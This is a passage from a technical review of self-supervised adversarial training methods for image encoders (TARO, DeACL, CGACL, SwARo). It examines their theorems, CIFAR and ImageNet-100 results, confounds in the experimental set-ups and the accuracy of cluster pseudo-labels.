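Kim, Ha and colleagues support TARO with two theorems. Write δ_pos for the perturbation found by an attack that uses only the positive, δ_con for one that also uses negatives, and δ_target for one aimed at another image. The theorems state that the following are likely to hold:

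$$\|\delta_{\text{pos}}\|_\infty < \|\delta_{\text{con}}\|_\infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta_{\text{target}}\|_\infty > \|\delta_{\text{pos}}\|_\infty$$

An attack with only a positive makes smaller changes to the image, and adding a target makes the changes larger. The proofs assume a linear model, one positive pair and one negative, and they replace cosine similarity with the absolute distance between outputs. The second proof also assumes that the target is further from the original image than the perturbation can reach.

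Neither proof works. Both derive the size of the best perturbation from the distance between the model's outputs, which is a different quantity. The second also defines the targeted attack as the perturbation that maximises the distance to the target, whereas TARO minimises it. The theorems compare models trained with different losses, but the proofs use the same model f throughout.

The conclusions are false in this linear setting, at least with the l-infinity budget used in the experiments. If f is linear, doubling δ doubles the distance between f(x + δ) and f(x). The best positive-only perturbation therefore uses the full budget, unless the model's output doesn't depend on its input. No permitted perturbation can be larger, so neither strict inequality can hold.

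The theorems would not apply to PGD even if they were true of an ideal attack. Each sign step moves every colour value by the same amount regardless of the loss, and only one value has to reach 8/255 for the perturbation to have the maximum l-infinity size. TARO takes ten steps of 2/255, which could cover that distance more than twice.

PGD fills the budget quickly in attacks on labelled classifiers. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255. After one step, 31.7% of the perturbation's values were at the limit, and after seven steps 86.9% were. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reports that when PGD is run to convergence, most solutions are at the corners of the permitted region, where every value is at its limit. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing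 Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that when PGD fails to fool a classifier, it often ends up cycling through the same few points on the region's edge. They saw no such cycles in the interior.

Larger perturbations do not necessarily do more damage. Yang and colleagues also tested an attack that keeps the gradient's magnitude and lets a hidden copy of the perturbation move outside the budget. Only 70.6% of its perturbation values were at the limit, yet it lowered accuracy to 42.88%, slightly below the 43.19% under PGD. If TARO's perturbations make better training examples, their direction is a more likely reason than their size.

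### Gains with and without negatives

Kim, Ha and colleagues tested TARO on CIFAR-10 with the same four training methods they had compared under untargeted attacks. They again used ResNet-18s and linear classifiers trained on clean images, with a test budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Attack in training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | untargeted | 78.14 | 42.89 | 27.19 |
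| RoCL | TARO | 80.06 | 45.37 | 27.95 |
| ACL | untargeted | 79.96 | 39.37 | 35.97 |
| ACL | TARO | 78.45 | 39.71 | 35.81 |
| SimSiam | untargeted | 71.78 | 32.28 | 24.41 |
| SimSiam | TARO | 74.87 | 44.71 | 36.39 |
| BYOL | untargeted | 72.65 | 16.20 | 0.01 |
| BYOL | TARO | 84.52 | 31.20 | 22.01 |

TARO raises the accuracy of SimSiam and BYOL by 12 to 22 points under both PGD and AutoAttack, and also raises their accuracy on clean images. Any gain for ACL is within the variation between runs. RoCL gains 2.5 points under PGD but less than one under AutoAttack, which still lowers its accuracy to 27.95%. With TARO, SimSiam reaches about the same accuracy under AutoAttack as ACL already had with an untargeted attack.

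The attack was not the only difference in the RoCL comparison. Kim, Ha and colleagues ran the RoCL baseline with its official code for 1,000 epochs using the LARS optimiser, but report training their own models for 800 epochs with plain stochastic gradient descent. The final linear classifiers also had different learning rates and training lengths. TARO's pseudocode omits RoCL's λ term, and in the earlier RoCL experiments, changing the positive in that term moved PGD accuracy by four to seven points, more than the 2.5-point gain reported here. For ACL, the CIFAR-10 baseline was a published checkpoint.

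SimSiam's gain from TARO depends partly on how the final classifier is trained. Under robust linear evaluation, TARO raises SimSiam's PGD accuracy from 37.84% to 45.57% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 31.44% to 39.25%. These gains of nearly eight points are still large, but they are about a third smaller than with a classifier trained on clean images.

BYOL's gain starts from an unusually weak baseline. In *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, Gowal and colleagues (2021) had already trained BYOL adversarially, under the name BYORL, and reached nearly state-of-the-art robustness on CIFAR-10 with as few as 500 labelled images. Kim, Ha and colleagues report that BYORL's published results include 37.88% for a ResNet-34 trained with ten attack steps. This is higher than the 31.20% their own BYOL encoder reached with TARO, although the ResNet-34 is a deeper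 network. An untargeted attack can evidently work without negatives when the rest of the training is suitable.

The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100. TARO raises RoCL's PGD accuracy from 17.17% to 18.91% and SimSiam's from 13.34% to 22.18%. SimSiam's clean accuracy also rises, from 24.43% to 36.02%, but stays ten points below RoCL's. When Kim, Ha and colleagues moved the CIFAR-100 encoders to CIFAR-10, SimSiam's PGD accuracy rose from 11.24% to 25.44% with TARO. RoCL gained only half a point under PGD and lost almost nine points on clean images.

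Kim, Ha and colleagues also report that TARO resists transferred perturbations better than RoCL and produces stronger ones. Their table supports this only if its row and column labels are swapped. With the labels swapped, RoCL has 59.73% accuracy and TARO 60.92% under perturbations built against a supervised classifier. The classifier has 70.40% accuracy under perturbations built against RoCL and 69.97% under those built against TARO. Both differences are about a point or less.

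### What a random target achieves

TARO gives the attack a target and chooses that target carefully. To separate the effects of these two changes, Kim, Ha and colleagues trained with a target drawn at random from the batch. For SimSiam, they also tried each half of the selection score alone.

| Target | RoCL clean | RoCL PGD | SimSiam clean | SimSiam PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.14 | 42.89 | 71.78 | 32.28 |
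| Random image | 79.26 | 43.45 | 73.25 | 42.85 |
| Highest entropy score | – | – | 78.43 | 40.35 |
| Highest similarity score | – | – | 72.90 | 44.59 |
| Highest combined score | 80.06 | 45.37 | 74.87 | 44.71 |

Using a random target instead of none raises SimSiam's PGD accuracy by 10.6 points, which is 85% of TARO's gain, but raises RoCL's by only 0.6 points, about 23% of the gain. Choosing the target by score rather than at random adds about 1.9 points for each method.

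This makes sense if SimSiam's attack mainly lacked a direction. RoCL's attack already pulls the anchor toward about a thousand negatives at every step, so adding a random target changes little. SimSiam's attack has no negatives, so a random target acts as its first one. An earlier test on a smaller dataset, CIFAR-5, fits this explanation. Random targets raised BYOL's PGD accuracy from 4.34% to 31.62% and SimSiam's from 36.53% to 47.58%.

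The explanation doesn't rule out an effect of the training loss. Kim, Ha and colleagues describe the untargeted SimSiam baseline as naïve adversarial training, while TARO's training loss has its own arrangement of three matches. If the baseline used a different arrangement, part of the ten-point jump comes from the training loss. Training with an untargeted attack and TARO's three-part loss would test this.

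The entropy score does 2.5 points worse than a random choice under PGD, probably because it gives the encoder much less varied perturbations. The entropy term depends only on the candidate, so the same image scores highest for every anchor in the batch. Using entropy alone therefore moves the whole batch towards that image. Weaker training examples would also explain the rise in clean accuracy to 78.43%.

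Adding entropy to similarity has little effect on robustness. PGD accuracy rises from 44.59% to 44.71% and AutoAttack accuracy from 36.12% to 36.39%. The scaling could be responsible, because if all the entropies in a batch are of similar size, they add nearly the same amount to every candidate after scaling, and the ranking depends on similarity. Kim, Ha and colleagues credit the entropy term with protecting clean accuracy, which does rise by 1.2 to 2 points with the combined score. The gain is given as a range because they list two clean accuracies, 74.06% and 74.87%, for what appears to be the same encoder.

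In practice, then, TARO probably aims at something close to the most similar other image in the batch.

### The targets chosen for aeroplanes

To see which images the score selects, Kim, Ha and colleagues collected the targets for CIFAR-10's aeroplane photographs and ran them through a supervised, adversarially trained network. The network classified about a third as ships or birds, the two classes it most often confuses aeroplanes with. The team reports a similar tendency for other classes, with charts for cars and deer.

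A third of the targets chosen by the score are classed as ships or birds, compared with 20% for random targets, so the score leads to confusable classes only somewhat more often than chance. The number of aeroplanes among the other two thirds matters more for the attack, since moving one aeroplane towards another may not cross any class boundary. These classes are the network's own predictions. A network that tends to mistake aeroplanes for ships and birds will have put some aeroplanes into those two groups, so their true share could be lower than a third.

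### Similar or dissimilar targets

Within a perturbation limit of 8/255, an attack can move a robust encoder's representation only a short way, so it is more likely to reach the boundary with a neighbouring class than to get near a distant one. This favours choosing a nearby image as the target, but the nearest images are also the most likely to share the anchor's class.

The semantic similarity attack makes the opposite choice. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, designed it to fool finished classifiers without using their list of classes, and presented it at CVPR. It changes image i to lower

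$$\max\big(0,\; s_{\text{own}} - \min_{j\neq i} s_j\big)$$

where s_own is the perturbed image's similarity to its clean version and s_j its similarity to another image j in the batch. The attack pushes the image away from its original and pulls it towards whichever image in the batch is *least* like it. In the batch with the cat, that would be the lorry, while TARO would pick the other cat. The minimum is recomputed at every step, so the target can change as the attack proceeds. TARO chooses its target once, before the attack starts. The pull stops when the perturbed image is no more similar to its original than to the least similar image in the batch.

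Against an undefended ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 99.96% of images with an average l2 change of 0.29. PGD succeeded on all of them but needed an average change of 1.28. Undefended networks are easy to fool, so the success rate is weak evidence about the choice of target. A harder test used a network trained with feature scattering, an adversarial training method that builds its perturbations without labels. A version of the attack restricted to fine texture lowered that network's accuracy from 89.98% to 60.43%. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method that uses labels, lowered it to almost the same level, 60.60%.

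Luo and colleagues did not train encoders on these perturbations, so their results cannot show whether aiming at a dissimilar image produces better training examples than aiming at a similar one, as TARO does. Running TARO with the least similar image in the batch as its target, and everything else unchanged, would test this directly.

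## Aiming at the centre of a dissimilar cluster

SwARo and TARO both aim each perturbation at one image from the current batch. Seo and colleagues' method, CGACL, aims at the centre of a cluster far from the image being perturbed. Seo and colleagues argue that raising the contrastive loss often gives weak perturbations because the result depends on how similar the images in the batch are. CGACL takes its two-stage design from DeACL, its closest untargeted rival. It beats DeACL under AutoAttack on all four datasets, but the two are level under PGD on CIFAR-10.

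### DeACL's two stages

RoCL and ACL learn useful representations and robustness at the same time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, do one after the other. In the clean stage, 1,000 epochs of ordinary SimCLR training produce an encoder f₁ that has no robustness. In the adversarial stage, f₁ stays fixed, and a copy of it, f₂, learns to give similar vectors even when the images are perturbed. The attack looks for

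$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{sim}\big(f_2(x+\delta),\,f_1(x)\big)$$

using five PGD steps of 2/255, and training then lowers

$$L = -\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f_2(x),f_1(x)\big) - \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f_2(x+\delta^*),f_2(x)\big)$$

The first term keeps f₂ accurate on clean images, and the second makes it robust. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 2. Their "CosSim" is a loss that falls as similarity rises, so an attack that maximises CosSim lowers the similarity.

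They also call f₁(x) a "pseudo-target", although the attack moves away from it. Here f₁(x) takes the place of the true label in supervised adversarial training, so the attack is untargeted. Like the positive-only versions of RoCL's attack, it uses no negatives.

At the start, it has the same weakness as the untargeted attack on SimSiam. While f₂ is still a copy of f₁, an unperturbed image has a similarity close to 1, so the gradient almost vanishes and PGD needs a random starting point. Each step then tends to amplify whichever part of the perturbation moves the encoder's output most.

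### Where DeACL's robustness comes from

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, DeACL reached 53.95% accuracy under PGD and 45.31% under AutoAttack. In the same comparison, RoCL reached 39.54% and 23.38%, and ACL reached 42.87% and 39.13%. DeACL, which uses an untargeted attack, outperformed RoCL by about 14 points under PGD and 22 under AutoAttack.

Most of the gain seems to come from how the adversarial stage is set up. RoCL and ACL use SimCLR's settings throughout: strong augmentation, a projector, negatives and very little weight decay (a penalty on large weights). DeACL's adversarial stage instead uses the settings of supervised adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues changed them one at a time:

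| Change to the adversarial stage | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.17 | 53.95 | 45.31 |
| f₂ starts from random weights | 79.47 | 54.06 | 44.63 |
| Projector added | 78.80 | 50.60 | 42.48 |
| Weight decay cut from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ | 81.88 | 40.45 | 34.77 |
| Contrastive term with negatives added | 72.19 | 39.32 | 34.18 |
| Strong augmentation of all images | 48.12 | 17.43 | 6.93 |

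Either restoring RoCL's weight decay or adding negatives brings PGD accuracy back to about RoCL's level. The training loss also matters. When Zhang and colleagues trained f₂ only to match perturbed images directly to f₁(x), PGD accuracy fell to 50.79%.

The clean stage can use methods other than SimCLR. With MoCo v2, another contrastive method, DeACL scored 53.97% under PGD and 46.29% under AutoAttack. With BYOL, which uses no negatives, it scored 52.42% and 44.14%, and two other methods without negatives did slightly worse. If false negatives in the clean stage made the final encoder fragile, the contrastive methods should have come last, but they did not.

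Separating the stages also saves time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that self-supervised training takes about ten times as many epochs as supervised training, and that PGD makes each epoch about seven times slower. Doing both at once would therefore take about 70 times as long as ordinary supervised training, while doing them in turn would take about 17 times as long. In practice, DeACL took 0.45 days on one GPU, and RoCL took 1.59 days on two.

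DeACL's advantage shrinks when the whole network is then fine-tuned with labels and adversarial images. It reaches 54.18% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, against 52.82% for ACL and 49.89% for a network without pre-training. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) still chose DeACL to make existing encoders robust, because it doesn't require a particular downstream task and takes much less computation than adversarial training from scratch.

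### How CGACL builds a perturbation

CGACL keeps DeACL's clean stage and changes the attack in the adversarial stage. It works as follows:

1. Train a SimCLR encoder f₁ for 1,000 epochs on clean images, and start f₂ as a copy of it.
2. At the start of each epoch, compute f₂'s representations of the training images and group them by spherical k-means. This version of k-means compares vectors by their direction alone, and a cluster's centre is the average direction of its members.
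3. Set a distance threshold equal to the average cosine distance between pairs of cluster centres.
4. For each image in a batch, find the centre of its own cluster and the centre of a cluster farther away than the threshold.
5. Perturb the image so that its vector moves away from its own centre and towards the distant one.
6. Update f₂, using ACL's dual batch normalisation.

Seo and colleagues choose the number of clusters by the silhouette score, which is high when images lie much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. This gave between 60 and 90 clusters on CIFAR-10, depending on the random seed, or about seven per class. It gave 100 or 110 on ImageNet-100, or about one per class.

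Their pseudocode computes the clusters with f₂ but also computes a vector for each image with f₁. That vector is probably a fixed reference for the training loss, as in DeACL. Using it to assign images to clusters would work less well as the two encoders became less similar.

The simplest objective that produces both movements in step 5 is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \mathrm{sim}\big(f_2(x+\delta),c_{\text{far}}\big) - \mathrm{sim}\big(f_2(x+\delta),c_{\text{own}}\big)$$

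where c_own and c_far are the two centres. Suppose a cat has a similarity of 0.8 to its own centre and −0.1 to the centre of a cluster of lorries. Along the unit sphere, the push away from c_own has length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, and the pull towards c_far has length 0.99. The target therefore has more influence on the direction than the push does. Neither centre depends on the other images in the batch.

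### A test on a frozen encoder

Before training with these perturbations, it is worth knowing whether they fool anything. Seo and colleagues trained a SimCLR encoder, froze it, and added a linear classifier trained with labels. They then compared four attacks, counting only the images that the classifier had got right:

- The cluster-guided attack moved each image away from its own centre and towards the centre of the n-th nearest cluster, with n at least 2.
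- The contrastive attack raised the contrastive loss.
- The DeACL attack lowered the similarity to the encoder's own vector for the clean image.
- The supervised attack raised the classifier's cross-entropy loss, using the true labels.

The cluster-guided attack used five PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. It fooled the classifier more often than existing methods did if n was large enough.

The need for a large n makes sense. With 70 clusters and ten equally common classes, about six clusters besides a cat's own contain mostly cats. If those are the nearest, any n up to 7 moves the cat towards other cats, and n must be at least 8 for the target to belong to another class. In training, the distance threshold serves the same purpose as a large n.

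The comparison is somewhat unfair to DeACL's attack. On a frozen encoder, the reference vector is the encoder's own output for the same image, so the similarity starts at exactly 1 and the gradient is initially zero. During training, f₂ moves away from f₁, so this disadvantage should shrink.

The encoder in this test also had no adversarial training, so perturbations that work well against it may not be the best ones for training an encoder that already resists small changes.

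### CGACL against DeACL

These are the results for a ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255 and a linear classifier trained on clean images:

| Dataset | Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DeACL | 80.17 | 53.95 | 45.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | CGACL | 83.19 | 54.09 | 50.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | DeACL | 52.79 | 30.74 | 20.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | CGACL | 51.56 | 31.34 | 23.12 |
| STL-10 | DeACL | 80.87 | 65.86 | 58.50 |
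| STL-10 | CGACL | 84.68 | 69.53 | 66.09 |
| ImageNet-100 | DeACL | 48.28 | 27.16 | 17.40 |
| ImageNet-100 | CGACL | 56.66 | 31.91 | 23.90 |

Seo and colleagues report improvements of up to 4.75 points under PGD, on ImageNet-100, and up to 7.59 points under AutoAttack, on STL-10. On the two CIFAR datasets, the PGD gains are only 0.14 and 0.60 points. Clean accuracy rises on three datasets and falls by 1.2 points on CIFAR-100.

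AutoAttack separates the methods much more clearly than PGD does. When AutoAttack replaces PGD on CIFAR-10, DeACL loses a further 8.6 points of accuracy and CGACL loses 4.0. CGACL also loses less than DeACL on the other three datasets. Training an encoder on images pushed towards other groups may help it resist AutoAttack's targeted attacks. The accuracy under each of AutoAttack's four attacks would show whether this is right.

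Seo and colleagues also show the smallest perturbation that fools each model on each of eight test photographs. Fooling CGACL takes the largest perturbation on all eight. On one CIFAR-10 photograph it takes 0.164 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.124 for DeACL. But these are eight selected photographs, and the accuracies above are much stronger evidence.

### Six network architectures

Seo and colleagues repeated the comparison with five more networks, including the small MobileNetV2 and the vision transformer ViT-Small. The table gives CGACL's lead over DeACL under AutoAttack, in percentage points.

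| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.61 | 2.64 | 3.14 | 5.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.78 | 2.78 | 7.59 | 6.50 |
| ResNet-34 | 2.30 | 1.86 | 5.43 | 6.50 |
| VGG16 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 5.00 | 6.56 |
| Inception-v2 | 1.54 | 1.62 | 5.41 | 7.84 |
| ViT-Small | 2.12 | 2.23 | 10.08 | 9.08 |

CGACL beats DeACL in all 24 cases, which would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good. But its gain with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the result most easily compared with earlier work, is unusually large. The other five networks gain 1.9 points on average on CIFAR-10, less than half as much. DeACL's ResNet-18 figures on the CIFAR datasets come from its original paper, while Seo and colleagues presumably trained the other networks with DeACL themselves, so a difference in set-up could explain some of the gap.

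Under PGD, CGACL and DeACL are within a point of each other in nine of the twelve CIFAR comparisons. Their scores are equal on CIFAR-10 with MobileNetV2, and DeACL leads by 0.07 points on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34. On ImageNet-100, CGACL leads under PGD by 4.2 to 8.6 points.

Clean accuracy falls in four of the 24 cases. The largest fall is for ViT-Small on CIFAR-10, from 82.09% to 77.60%. MobileNetV2 loses 1.9 points on STL-10, ResNet-18 loses 1.2 on CIFAR-100, and ViT-Small loses 0.1 on ImageNet-100.

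On ImageNet-100, the five other networks gain between four and ten points of clean accuracy. A better attack direction probably doesn't explain all of this gain. Zhang and colleagues chose DeACL's settings on CIFAR-10, and those settings may work poorly on larger photographs. One version of DynACL, an untargeted method, scores 56.24% on clean ImageNet-100 images with a ResNet-18, almost the same as CGACL and eight points above DeACL.

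### Training time

The times below are in hours on a single RTX 2080 Ti. The last column is DeACL's total minus the time CGACL spent on its clean stage, which assumes that DeACL's clean stage took equally long.

| Dataset | DeACL, total | CGACL, total | CGACL, clustering | CGACL, adversarial training | DeACL, adversarial training (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.34 | 12.93 | 1.18 | 4.38 | 1.98 |
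| CIFAR-100 | 9.23 | 10.45 | 1.01 | 2.21 | 2.00 |
| STL-10 | 52.92 | 77.93 | 13.38 | 31.57 | 19.94 |
| ImageNet-100 | 204.85 | 215.66 | 8.42 | 16.29 | 13.91 |

CGACL takes 38% longer than DeACL on CIFAR-10 and 5% longer on ImageNet-100. Both are much faster than AdvCL, an untargeted single-stage method that took almost 86 hours on CIFAR-10.

Clustering accounts for only a third of the extra time CGACL takes over DeACL on CIFAR-10. Most of the rest comes from adversarial training, which CGACL runs for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 100 on CIFAR-100. Both methods spend about the same time on adversarial training on CIFAR-100, so DeACL's adversarial stage on CIFAR-10 was probably about half as long as CGACL's.

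### What else changed besides the attack

The two methods differ in more than the length of training. On CIFAR-10, Seo and colleagues used batches of 512 images, a weight decay of 10⁻⁴ and the LARS optimiser in the clean stage, while Zhang and colleagues used batches of 256, a weight decay of 10⁻⁵ and plain stochastic gradient descent. Both groups trained their final classifiers for 25 epochs, but on CIFAR-100 CGACL's classifier had an initial learning rate of 10, whereas Zhang and colleagues give 0.1 for DeACL's.

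CGACL also sets λ to 6. If this λ weights robustness in the same way as DeACL's, it is unlikely to explain the gain on CIFAR-10. When Zhang and colleagues raised DeACL's λ from 2 to 5, PGD accuracy rose from 53.95% to 55.10%, but AutoAttack accuracy fell from 45.31% to 44.82% and clean accuracy fell from 80.17% to 75.70%. CGACL instead has the same PGD accuracy as DeACL and higher AutoAttack and clean accuracy.

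Dual batch normalisation could more plausibly explain some of CGACL's higher clean accuracy, and perhaps some of its robustness. It made a large difference in ACL, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention it for DeACL.

Longer training is a weaker explanation for CGACL's 6.5-point lead under AutoAttack on ImageNet-100, because the adversarial stages took similar times there. The cleanest test would be to train DeACL with CGACL's batch normalisation, λ and number of epochs, so that only the attack differed.

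### Why SwARo's results point the other way

In the experiments by Wahed and colleagues, SwARo's cluster-guided attack did not improve PGD accuracy. This conflicts with CGACL's results less than it seems to, because on CIFAR-10 under PGD, SwARo scored 2.9 points lower than the untargeted method it was compared with, and CGACL scored only 0.1 points higher than its own untargeted comparison. CGACL's clearest gains are under AutoAttack and on larger images, where there are no results for SwARo.

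The choice of target could still explain part of the difference. SwARo aims at a randomly drawn photograph, whose vector reflects its background and framing as well as its subject. If two images in the same cluster have an average similarity of 0.5, a typical image has a similarity of about √0.5 = 0.71 to the cluster's centre, so only half of its vector's squared length lies along the cluster's shared direction and the rest is peculiar to that photograph. An attack aimed at the photograph uses some of its perturbation budget to imitate those peculiarities, which average out in a cluster's centre. Averaging within true classes also tightened Zou and Liu's bound.

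CGACL also does more than SwARo to avoid targets from the anchor's own class. On CIFAR-10, about one in ten of SwARo's targets belongs to that class. Clustering alone would barely reduce this, because if CGACL picked any cluster other than the anchor's own, six of the 69 candidates (9%) would contain the same class. The distance threshold should exclude most of these. However, Seo and colleagues found that changing the threshold made little difference, so avoiding same-class targets may not be the main reason for CGACL's better results.

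SwARo's and CGACL's attacks also differ in how strongly they push an image away from its own group. In SwARo's attack, the image's own second view is one of about 500 negatives. If a batch has 256 images, τ is 0.5, and the image's similarities are 0.9 to its own second view, 0.5 to other images of the same class and 0.1 to everything else, the attack pulls towards the partner with a weight of about 1 and pushes away from the second view and the class with a combined weight of about 0.2. In the simplest form of CGACL's attack, the push and the pull have equal weights. A perturbed image that has moved away from its own group is also a harder example for a loss that trains the encoder to bring it back.

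The choice of baseline may matter as much as any of this. TARO helped SimSiam, whose untargeted attack had no negatives, far more than it helped RoCL. DeACL's attack has no negatives either, so adding a target could probably improve CGACL more than SwARo.

Two changes to CGACL would help separate these explanations. The attack could aim at one random photograph from the distant cluster instead of the cluster's centre, which would show how much averaging helps. It could also aim at the centre of a randomly chosen cluster, to test how much distance matters.

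## How accurate the pseudo-labels need to be

SwARo and CGACL both assume that images in different clusters usually belong to different classes. This assumption fails when a cluster mixes several classes or one class fills several clusters. On CIFAR-10, splitting classes matters far more than mixing them, so purer clusters would barely improve the choice of targets. However, CGACL's robustness hardly changes with the choice of target, so its attack may not need accurate pseudo-labels.

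### Cluster purity

The purity of a cluster is the share of its images that belong to its most common class. A cluster of 80 cats, 15 dogs and 5 deer has a purity of 0.8. Seo and colleagues average this share over all clusters. The usual definition, in Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering*, gives larger clusters more weight:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\max_{j}\,|\omega_k\cap c_j|$$

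Here N is the number of images, ω_k is the set of images in cluster k, and c_j is the set in class j. The two versions give the same value if the clusters are equally large. If one cluster has 900 images and a purity of 0.6, and another has 100 images and a purity of 1, the plain average is 0.80 and the weighted average is 0.64.

Seo and colleagues measured purity for SimCLR encoders and for encoders trained with labels:

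| Dataset | Clusters used by CGACL | Purity, contrastive | Purity, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60–90 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100–200 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| STL-10 | 140–215 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet-100 | 100–110 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

They conclude that contrastive clusters are comparable to supervised ones and group images by meaning. This conclusion is reasonable for three of the datasets, but on CIFAR-100 the most common class makes up less than half of an average cluster.

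Purity also tends to rise with the number of clusters, and reaches 1 if every image has its own cluster. This gives CIFAR-10, with about seven clusters per class, an advantage over ImageNet-100, with about one. Splitting a class between clusters is the error that matters most for choosing targets, but it does not lower purity.

### How often a target shares the anchor's class

On CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen image has the anchor's class 10% of the time. To illustrate how much clusters help, suppose there are K equally large clusters, each with 81% of its images from one class and the other 19% spread evenly over the remaining nine. Two random images from the same cluster then share a class with probability

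$$s = 0.81^2 + 9\times\left(\frac{0.19}{9}\right)^2 \approx 0.66$$

About 1/K of all random pairs come from the same cluster. If q is the probability that two images from different clusters share a class, the overall 10% must equal s/K + (1 − 1/K)q, so

$$q = \frac{0.1 - 0.66/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

With 10 clusters, q is (0.1 − 0.066)/0.9, or 3.8%. With 70 clusters it is (0.1 − 0.0094)/0.986, or 9.2%. The same calculation for other purities, and for the 1,000 clusters that SwARo used, gives:

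| Purity | 10 clusters | 70 clusters | 1,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8.0% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| 0.81 | 3.8% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 8.7% | 9.9% |

With 70 clusters, 8.7% of targets would still come from the anchor's class even if every cluster were pure, because requiring the target to come from a different cluster excludes only one of that class's seven clusters.

A distance threshold could help if clusters of the same class lie close together. If, for a cat in one of the seven cat clusters, it excluded all seven as targets, the effect would be the same as merging them, and the 9.2% would fall to 3.8%. CGACL aims at a cluster's centre, so a more relevant figure for it is how often the target cluster's most common class is the anchor's. Under the same assumptions, a perfect threshold would lower that figure from 9.0% to 2.1%. The remaining cases are images in the wrong cluster,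 such as a cat in a dog cluster that the attack moves towards a cat cluster.

Real clusters differ in size, and they probably mix similar classes more often than dissimilar ones. A cluster of cat images may also be closer to some dog images than to other cat images.

### Changing the threshold and the number of clusters

Seo and colleagues multiplied CGACL's usual distance threshold by factors from 0.25 to 1.5 and measured AutoAttack accuracy:

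| Factor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 49.58 | 23.86 | 67.11 | 25.38 |
| 0.5 | 50.36 | 24.05 | 66.53 | 24.72 |
| 0.75 | 50.59 | 23.56 | 66.84 | 24.26 |
| 1.0 (default) | 50.09 | 23.12 | 66.09 | 23.90 |
| 1.25 | 49.16 | 22.91 | 66.28 | 23.98 |
| 1.5 | 49.29 | 23.15 | 67.29 | 23.92 |
| DeACL | 45.31 | 20.34 | 58.50 | 17.40 |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays between 49.16% and 50.59%, and CGACL beats DeACL at every threshold on every dataset. Under PGD, the CIFAR-10 results are also fairly stable, but CGACL scores slightly below DeACL at three of the six thresholds.

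The lowest threshold beats the default on three of the four datasets, even though it excludes the fewest clusters and so is the most likely to allow targets from the anchor's own class. This suggests that such targets do little harm. The 1.5-point gain on ImageNet-100 is about four times the standard deviation between runs at the default threshold, so it is probably real.

The number of clusters also made little difference once there were enough of them. Seo and colleagues tried 10 to 100 clusters on CIFAR-10 and up to 275 on STL-10. The number selected using the silhouette score was always above the point where the results levelled off.

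Their explanation is that contrastive clusters group images by meaning, so even nearby clusters probably show different things. But a cluster's purity is no evidence that it differs from its neighbours. The explanation also fits poorly with the same team's test on a frozen encoder, where the attack needed a distant target to beat existing methods. On CIFAR-100, where the clusters are much less pure, the results vary just as little.

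The exact target probably matters little during training. SwARo's results barely changed between 25 and 10,000 clusters, and random targets gave SimSiam most of TARO's gain. The benefit of using a target could come mainly from having a stable direction away from the image's own group, although Seo and colleagues argue that moving towards a dissimilar group makes the attack stronger.

CGACL's flat results may be weak evidence that the target doesn't matter, because the pseudocode doesn't specify which cluster the attack uses when several lie beyond the threshold. If it picks one at random, about nine in ten targets would belong to another class even at the lowest threshold, so the test would hardly change the share of bad targets. If it picks the nearest, the evidence is much stronger. Shuffling the images between clusters before computing the centres would be a clearer test, because the pseudo-labels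 would then carry no information about class.

### Wrong pseudo-labels as training targets

Semi-supervised adversarial training gives more direct evidence about the effect of wrong pseudo-labels. A classifier trained on a few labelled images guesses labels for the rest, and adversarial training then treats the guesses as correct. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) trained on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images with true labels and 16,000 with pseudo-labels, and deliberately made some of the pseudo-labels wrong. Accuracy under attack stayed nearly level until about 20% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, and it fell by less than ten percentage points when half were wrong.

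A weak classifier's mistakes are less random, but they also did fairly little harm. With 48% of the pseudo-labels wrong, the network was still 6.3 points more accurate under attack than the best networks trained on the labelled images alone. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the extra images mainly teach the network to keep its predictions stable around each image, which it can learn even when the label is wrong.

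Other results show more damage from wrong pseudo-labels. In *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (2024), raising the share of wrong pseudo-labels on CIFAR-100 from 30% to around 50% lowered clean accuracy by around 30% and robustness by around 20%. *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* (2019) reports that both measures improved clearly when the share of correct pseudo-labels on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, rose from about 82% to about 90%.

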